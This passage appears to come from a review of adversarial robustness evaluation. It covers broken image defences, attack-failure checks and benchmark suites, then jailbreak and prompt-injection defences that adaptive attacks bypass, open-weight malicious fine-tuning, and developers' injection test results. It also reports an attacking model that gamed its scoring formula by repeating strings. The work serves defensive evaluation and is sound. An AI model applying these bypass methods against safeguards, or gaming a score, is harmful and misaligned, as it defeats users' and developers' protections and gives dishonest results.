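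Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), deliberately masked gradients. Each layer kept only its largest outputs and set the rest to zero, so changing the image by less than 0.1% could alter which outputs survived and make the loss jump. The designers combined this with adversarial training and claimed 50.0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it for 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Robust accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the defence. It was this low because the weak attacks used in training did not find the damaging inputs, so the network never learned to resist them.

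### Checks on the attack

An evaluator can often tell that an attack is weak without knowing how to fix it. A perfect attack would satisfy certain relationships by definition, so a result that violates one shows the attack is not perfect. Athalye and colleagues listed five of these warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist the following year.

| What the results should show | Why |
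| --- | --- |
| Iterated attacks succeed at least as often as single-step ones | An iterated attack can take the same step and then improve on it |
| A larger budget raises the success rate | Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed |
| With an unlimited budget, the attack always succeeds | The attacker can turn the input into an example of another class |
| White-box attacks succeed at least as often as black-box ones | An attacker who knows everything can also run every black-box attack |
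| Doubling the number of iterations changes nothing | If success is still rising, the search stopped too early, and a real attacker could continue |
| Random search finds nothing that the gradient attack missed | Random changes rarely hit the worst case, so a directed search should find at least as much |

The third check showed that a defence based on error-correcting codes, which combined many small classifiers, had been tested with a weak attack. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could move by half its range. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy for ten classes. The designers had seen accuracy fall as the budget grew and took this as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code made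 the gradient numerically unstable. When they removed the chain, changed the loss and added restarts, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Thermometer encoding failed the fourth check in its designers' own paper. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy against their white-box attack and 67% against examples transferred from another network. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%. Another defence, which trained several networks to differ in their predictions, was tested with too few iterations. Its designers ran 10 steps of PGD, and a later re-evaluation with 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%.

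A violated check shows that an attack is weak, but not how weak. Croce and Hein tested nine networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and on eight of them a black-box attack did better than all of their gradient attacks. For one adversarially trained network, the best gradient attack left 90.57% robust accuracy and the black-box attack left 88.56%. The gradient attacks missed some damaging inputs, but the designer's claim of 89.62% was only slightly too high.

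Passing the checks doesn't prove much either. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A completely ineffective defence could pass them all, while some of the strongest defences known at the time, including Mądry's adversarial training, did not satisfy every item. They based the list on mistakes in several earlier evaluations and expected future mistakes to be different. They ask readers to consider how each item applies to the particular defence, and say that following the list blindly would probably do more harm than good.

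### Indicators of attack failure

The checks compare the results of whole attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six automatic measurements of the search within an attack.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the calculation returns an error | Use a smooth approximation (BPDA) |
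| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the gradient over nearby points or random choices (EOT) |
| Silent success | The search passed through a damaging input but returned a harmless one | Keep the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
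| Transfer failure | The input fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

For the fourth indicator, suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5.0 to 1.0, and 0.2 of that decrease comes in the last ten steps. Those steps account for 0.2/4.0 = 5% of the total decrease, so the search has not finished. The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few inputs before running the attack, because following useless gradients on the whole test set would waste computation.

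Pintor and colleagues found that silent success was a widespread programming error. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Owotogbe and colleagues found two of the four, CleverHans and Foolbox, inactive in January 2026, so anyone using an old copy should check how it picks its final image.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations were unreliable and on two controls with sound evaluations, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The indicators flagged problems in all seven defences and in neither control. After the remedies were applied, robust accuracy on the seven fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. The test used mostly known failures and 100 images per network, so it does not show how often the indicators would miss a new kind of failure.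 Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered. The remedies for the last two indicators are also hard to automate, because someone has to understand the defence well enough to write a new loss.

### Scoring each input by its worst result

Evaluators who run several attacks have to combine the results. Suppose attack A breaks six of ten inputs, numbers 1 to 6, and attack B breaks five, numbers 4 to 8. Scored separately, they leave robust accuracies of 40% and 50%. But an attacker can use whichever works on a given input, and between them the two attacks break numbers 1 to 8. Only two inputs survive, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. In symbols, with a score of 1 if the model withstands attack a on input x and 0 if it does not:

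mean over x [ min over a (score) ] ≤ min over a [ mean over x (score) ]

The left-hand side takes the worst result for each input and then averages these results. The right-hand side averages each attack's results and then picks the best attack, which gives 40% in the example. Carlini and colleagues recommend the left-hand side, which also avoids unhelpful conclusions such as "defence 1 is better against attack A and defence 2 is better against attack B".

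The difference is usually smaller than in this example. On one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks, the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy and the four attacks combined left 29.35%.

Defences that make random choices need more care, because useless attacks can appear to succeed against them. Tramèr and colleagues examined one that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time by chance. If a model errs at random on 5% of attempts, 20 useless attacks would produce at least one error on about 64% of inputs, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Whether these errors count as successful attacks depends on the threat model. An attacker who may make 20 attempts at each image would succeed that often. If the attacker has only one attempt, the evaluator should average each attack's success rate over the model's random choices before taking the worst attack.

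### Standard suites or an attack built for one defence

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could run it without tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as robust on an input only if all four fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the ratio loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's scores.

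"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" (2020) tested AutoAttack on 49 networks from then-recent papers, all without random components. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The ensemble needed different kinds of attack because any one could fail badly. On one network, Auto-PGD measured a robust accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the ratio loss.

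AutoAttack's estimate can also be very close to the true robust accuracy. One of the digit classifiers has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack's figure was 93.96%, so it was at most 0.64 points too high. But the network's designers had trained it to be easy to analyse, and a defence that masks gradients may be much harder to evaluate accurately.

At almost the same time, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they studied. Pintor and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, since they ran AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD methods (apparently without specific targets for the ratio loss) alongside attacks fitted to each defence. The table gives the percentage of images that each defence still classified correctly.

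| Defence | Original evaluation | Better of the two automatic attacks | Attack fitted to the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of unusual inputs | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with a modified output layer | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Rejection of unfamiliar inputs | 75 | 2 | 3 |

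In four of the seven cases, the automatic attacks did as well as the fitted one, give or take two images in a hundred. In the other three, they left robust accuracy between 12 and 50 points too high. All three defences either make random choices, have a jagged loss or include a step with no gradient. The full suite would probably have narrowed the gap, since it includes Square Attack and has a special mode for random defences. On a k-WTA network, the complete AutoAttack left 18.50%, compared with 0.16% for Tramèr and colleagues' attack. (The two groups may have tested different copies, since the claimed accuracies were 52.4% and 50.0%.)

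The fitted attack on k-WTA required about two million gradient calculations per image and people who had studied the defence, whereas AutoAttack's gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. A suite is therefore the sensible first test. A model it breaks may need no further testing, so evaluators can save fitted attacks for the models it fails to break. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defence, not the ultimate attack.

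A suite is also better for comparing defences, because they all face the same attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others published in 2021, tests submitted image classifiers with AutoAttack. By November 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models and listed the best known accuracy figure for each beside AutoAttack's. The best known figure matters because designers can tune a defence, deliberately or not, to a fixed, public set of attacks. RobustBench later added the white-box check from the list above, as a warning for models on which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks.

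The defences may still be less robust than the rankings suggest. Pintor and colleagues ran the two Auto-PGD attacks on six recent defences, most of them from RobustBench. The attacks sometimes failed against every defence, even with no limit on the size of the change. Damaging inputs certainly exist when there is no limit, so the search was missing some, though perhaps none within the official budget of 8/255. Other researchers have tried to build stronger suites by having a program choose the attacks and their settings. One of these, Adaptive AutoAttack, gives somewhat lower figures than the original but takes much more computation.

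The cycle of defence and re-evaluation had not produced a general solution by May 2026, when *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviewed the same history. Adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, but it requires a lot of computation for large models and protects only against the kind of change used in training. The review found no defence that is robust in practice, comes with proofs, and scales to the image-and-text systems now in use.

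## Evaluating language models and their safeguards

A large language model generates text in reply to a text input, called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and many add safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen the prompt or the reply. They also build agents, in which a model can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. Evaluators test models, safeguards and agents by attacking them, but several assumptions behind worst-case testing on images do not hold for text.

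### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something the model will read while working for somebody else. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on how it tested the model) gives the example of an agent that summarises an email containing hidden instructions to leak the user's recent messages.

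*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the developer's wishes, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. The attacker also has more control in a jailbreak, writing the whole prompt and reading the reply. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually controls only one document among many, much as the attacker in the PDF malware study could add keywords but not remove them.

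### An attacker without a budget

Image tests limit the attacker to small changes to an original picture, so that the correct answer stays the same. A jailbreak has no original prompt to stay close to, and working instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything.

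This is more realistic than a pixel budget, but it removes the scale on which evaluators compared models. A model that fails within a minute and one that resists experts for a month may both have a worst-case error of 100%. Some evaluators now measure attack strength by the number of attempts instead. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers using strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100.

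If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate was lower, which suggests that some test scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. The average per attempt doesn't show this variation.

Even without a budget, evaluators have to exclude some prompts. For example, a model that repeats harmful text the attacker typed has revealed nothing new. Rando and colleagues note that the field has no clear standard for which prompts to allow.

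### Searching through words

A gradient attack on an image can change a pixel slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.56. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These cannot be adjusted by small amounts, so the search has to swap whole tokens, and one swap can change the reply unpredictably. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 ways to fill 20 positions. Nasr and colleagues point out that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known attack, uses 256,000 queries to choose 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each).

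The search also lacks a good loss, because no formula measures how harmful a paragraph is in the way that cross-entropy measures an image classifier's error. Gradient attacks instead maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues conclude that the best attacks now often come from human experts. An automated search that finds nothing is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier with usable gradients.

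Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers deliberately chose the harder problem of studying real attackers, when they could have limited the attacker to, for example, a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can measure it precisely, but they want narrower problems with formal definitions for tracking scientific progress. Such problems would make comparisons easier, but passing a test with a short prefix would not show how a model handles an attacker who writes a much longer prompt.

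### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An image has a correct label to check the classifier's answer against, but a reply to a jailbreak has none. Early evaluators searched the reply for certain phrases, and most now ask a second language model to judge whether it is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with these automated judges:

- Many count every reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless.
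- An attacker can fool the judge as well as the model.
- A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge may get a near-perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies.

People do not always do better. Someone without expertise can hardly tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Repeated attempts make a judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and an attacker makes 200 attempts at each request but gets only harmless replies. The judge will record at least one success on about 87% of requests, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. A fallible judge can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, whereas a weak search in image attacks could only make a model look safer.

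Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking model exploit the formula used to score its attacks. In one test, it learned that repeating a string many times raised its score, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score did not measure how well the defence worked, so the researchers checked all their reported successes by hand to exclude such cases.

Prompt injections are often easier to score because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. But in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

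Developers and attackers may also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain content, not find a correct answer. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. An evaluator who judges each answer separately would miss the harm.

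### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new image defence included an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues found that papers on language model defences had mostly gone back to testing with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general attack programs not adapted to the defence. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences to see how much difference adapting the attacks made.

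Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and black-box with only the final text. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power at every level, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it would take to break it.

They used four families of search, and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence:

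- gradient search, which they tried on only one defence because it is still unreliable for text
- reinforcement learning, which adjusts an attacking language model according to how well its attempts score
- evolutionary search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario
- human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes

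Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email, chat and travel bookings. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the automated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
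| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, whereas the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. The static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text so that the model does not follow instructions in it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

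Keeping a defense's design secret may add little protection, as attacks on MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions probably came from a document the agent read and not from the user. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked.

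Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates cannot be compared between defences, because the tests differed. They also left out defences that make the agent settle on a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would have failed against these defences in most of the scenarios they chose, because injected text cannot change a plan already made. Such designs suit only some tasks, but they are an important exception to the general result.

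The study draws four lessons:

1. Small static evaluations can mislead.
2. Automated attacks are useful, but withstanding them does not show that a defence is robust.
3. Human attackers still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss.
4. Automated judges can be unreliable.

### Why static attack sets mislead

A static attack set contains prompts that worked on some earlier model. Developers may since have trained newer models to resist those prompts or similar ones, so a low success rate may show only that a model resists old attacks. When Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters on the words that spammers had already used, the filters recovered in the same limited sense.

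Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard static attack and their evolutionary search on the same systems. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
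| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect against the static attack. Under the adaptive search, MELON's result is close to that of Model Armor, which the static attack beat almost as often as it succeeded with no defence.

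The static attack was even less informative with GPT-5 Mini. It failed every time, whether the model had any of these seven defences or none, so a 0% success rate after adding a filter would not have shown that the filter worked. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases and against the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

Static test sets are still useful because they take few resources to run, give every model the same test, and show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. A model that fails one of these tests has a real problem, provided the judge scored its response correctly.

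### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the human attackers in all 29, which might suggest that automated testing misses almost a third of what people can find.

However, the comparison favours the humans. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to a few hundred people tried each one. The search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would do significantly better, because results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

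The result therefore supports using a crowd as well as a program, but it does not show that a typical expert beats the program. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly which defences are in place, and suggest that researchers who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand.

### What a filter is still worth

Nasr and colleagues defeated all four filters, but they concede that filters are easy to deploy and can still stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Most attackers may be of this kind, so a filter that an expert can bypass could still prevent a lot of harm.

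The paper's own data support this for some filters more than others. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, but PromptGuard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. These results come from one attack template, and the filters may do better on others. Still, a vendor who claims that a filter stops unsophisticated attackers should have to show it, and a static set of attacks is a suitable test of that narrower claim.

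The protection a filter gives depends on how many attackers adapt. If 90% of attackers reused the static attack and 10% adapted as the search did, 37% would succeed without a filter (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100%), about 7% with PIGuard (0.1 × 71%), and about 33% with PromptGuard. If every attacker adapted, 71% would succeed against PIGuard.

An evaluation of a filter should therefore report the success rates of static and adaptive attacks, with and without the filter. It should also report how much more effort the attacker needs. PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack from 13 to 46, and the true increase was larger because the median excludes scenarios that the search never broke. The extra queries hardly matter to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the system, but they may matter to one who will lose their account after five suspicious messages.

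The report also needs to include how much a safeguard hinders ordinary users. With PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest advantage if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

### When the attacker can change the weights

All these attackers change only a model's input text. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can also retrain the model, and any safeguards that run on the developer's servers no longer apply. Rando and colleagues call this attacker strictly more powerful than one who can only change inputs.

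Developers of earlier open-weight models often measured how frequently the released version refused harmful requests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers went further by retraining the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measuring what it could do in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work and calls the retraining "malicious fine-tuning".

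The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser, and on security exercises, with a computer terminal.

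On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this capability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

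In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused these exercises, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts might be practical on a private copy of some software but would probably attract attention on a live system.

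These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. As with any attack, the measured abilities are only a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might get more out of the model, including more varied training data, better tools and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

The comparison with other open-weight models errs in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison understates how dangerous those models could become and overstates how much gpt-oss adds. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it does not help establish how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases that each add only a little could together reach a high level of risk.

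### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 cites and repeats Nasr and colleagues' warning about static tests. It reports four tests of prompt injection. The table shows results for the model with extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Scenarios and attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
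| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public competition set | 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models | 28 scenarios, up to 15 attempts | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | Adaptive tool, tuned on earlier models | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | Adaptive tool, tuned on the test scenarios | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
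| Web browsing | Professional human attackers | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% |

Reporting success rates by both attempt and scenario is useful because the two can differ widely. In the coding test, only about 1 attempt in 180 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts broke almost a third of the scenarios.

In the adaptive coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models and then used the results on Opus 5. This was a transfer attack, which on image classifiers often missed much of what a direct attack could find. This limited the attacker's access, even though Anthropic describes the adaptive tests as deliberately permissive because real attackers do not know the exact scenario and risk detection with every attempt. The competition set came from a collaboration that included the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the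 US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its scenarios are more realistic than most, but its attacks do not adapt to the model under test.

Anthropic also used the competition set to compare developers. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 20.0% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. That would favour the competitors, so the difference in testing is unlikely to explain the gap between their models and Anthropic's. The comparison covers only these 1,130 attacks.

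A model's rank can also depend on the task. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in less than 0.5% of coding attempts. In the browser test, they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct prompt injections rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

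Figures from successive system cards do not form a reliable trend, because the attacks change as well as the models. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, every attack in a coding environment failed. In July, attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking turned off. Unless the newer model was far weaker, the attacker had improved. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5.

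Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that the progress is mostly on average failures, not the worst case. The Opus 5 results without safeguards fit that description. The 0% result with safeguards in the browser test is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents it as a possible solution, but notes that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

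The harder the attackers tried, the more confidence the 0% result deserves. Anthropic's account of the test gives the number of attempts per scenario (ten), but not how many people wrote the attacks, how long they spent, or whether they could practise against the safeguards. A public contest with rewards for breaking Opus 5 was still being prepared when the card was published.

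## The expertise, time and independence an evaluator needs

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attackers were not good enough. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know what skills the attackers had, how long they tried and whether they wanted to succeed.

Results for GPT-5 Mini suggest how much the attackers matter. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, prompt injections adapted by hand to the scenarios succeeded against this model 2.1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. The scenarios differed, so the attackers may not account for the whole gap, but a designer who had seen only the first figure would probably have thought the model nearly safe. *AgentDyn* concludes more cautiously that attacks currently lag behind defences and that strong attacks on the newest models are hard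 to find.

### Four kinds of knowledge

An evaluator has to know the application well enough to tell which changes an attacker can make and which are worth making. Without that knowledge, evaluators simulate attacks that nobody could carry out, such as deleting keywords from a PDF, and overlook easy ones. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from computer vision. Objects made to fool a camera often work in some frames of a video and fail in others. An evaluator who tests only single photographs could badly overestimate the danger to a system that compares frames.

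An evaluator also needs skill in optimisation and debugging. A programming error can make an attack fail, and the evaluator may then report the model as robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend testing the attack itself. The evaluator can run it on a similar network without the defence, on defences that others have already broken, and on a model built to be weak. If the attack fails on these too, it is probably faulty.

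People trained in security habitually ask what an informed opponent would do next. Evaluators without this habit often simulate an attacker who does not know about the defence, or reuse the attack that the defence was trained on. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for using tests with an unaware attacker as evidence that a defence works. Carlini and David Wagner ran such tests in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against a weak attacker. They later regretted not making that clear, and discouraged others from citing the paper to justify such tests.

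Evaluators also need statistics to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose one defence keeps 50% accuracy under attack on 100 images and another keeps 45% on a different 100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about seven percentage points, so the five-point gap could easily be luck, and a designer who relies on it may deploy the worse defence.

### What practitioners know

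In 2020 few organisations had this combination of skills. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Only five had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Many security analysts assumed that the large companies behind libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already tested those libraries against such attacks.

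Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. Owotogbe and colleagues found that open-source tools mostly support evasion attacks, so the tools do not match the concern about poisoning well.

The sample left out start-ups. Most of the organisations in it worked in security-sensitive fields, and all had fairly mature machine learning programmes, so the average organisation of the time was probably less prepared.

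Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) draws on earlier studies of practitioners, which found that awareness of the attacks was generally low and that even those who knew about them struggled to evaluate their own models. The paper attributes this partly to how little universities teach about the subject.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks. They report that greater concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This is weak evidence that security habits are a separate skill, because the survey had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 cybersecurity conference. The p-values were 0.017 and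 0.035 for the two questions about security and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two about machine learning. A standard correction for all six comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.008, and neither security result meets that threshold.

### Inside systems with millions of users

Evtimov and colleagues had a rare chance to attack deployed systems with full access to the software and the models. Their team, mostly from Microsoft, combined expertise in AI robustness, machine learning theory, the reliability of large systems and systems security. The paper describes their experience but does not name the systems or count the flaws.

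They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model fails to stop an invalid input, later models process data they were never meant to handle. Making each model more accurate does not fix such errors, and a specialist in gradient attacks who tested the models one at a time would probably miss them. This is a good argument for an evaluation team with mixed expertise.

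The team seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even though they knew every component and parameter. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. To judge how well such a lockout would work, an evaluator has to record the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

Flaws can be hard to fix after release. In some systems, other code depended on the statistical pattern of a model's outputs, so engineers had to keep the old version running until the new one had processed enough data. Model vulnerabilities often persisted for long periods, which makes finding them before deployment more valuable.

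### Designers and outsiders as attackers

Designers have advantages as evaluators of their own defences. They know how the defence works and where it might be weak, already have it running, and can test each version and fix what fails.

Designers can struggle to find the motivation to break their own defences. Carlini and colleagues note that after putting a lot of work into a defence, a designer easily assumes that it works, especially if the standard attacks fail. The designer then has to "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as possible to prove the defence useless, because stopping too early leaves some attacks untried.

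In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which shows that a well-intentioned evaluation can still miss attacks that work. The designers may have been less motivated to break their own defences, or they may have had less experience than Tramèr and colleagues, who had broken many defences before. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

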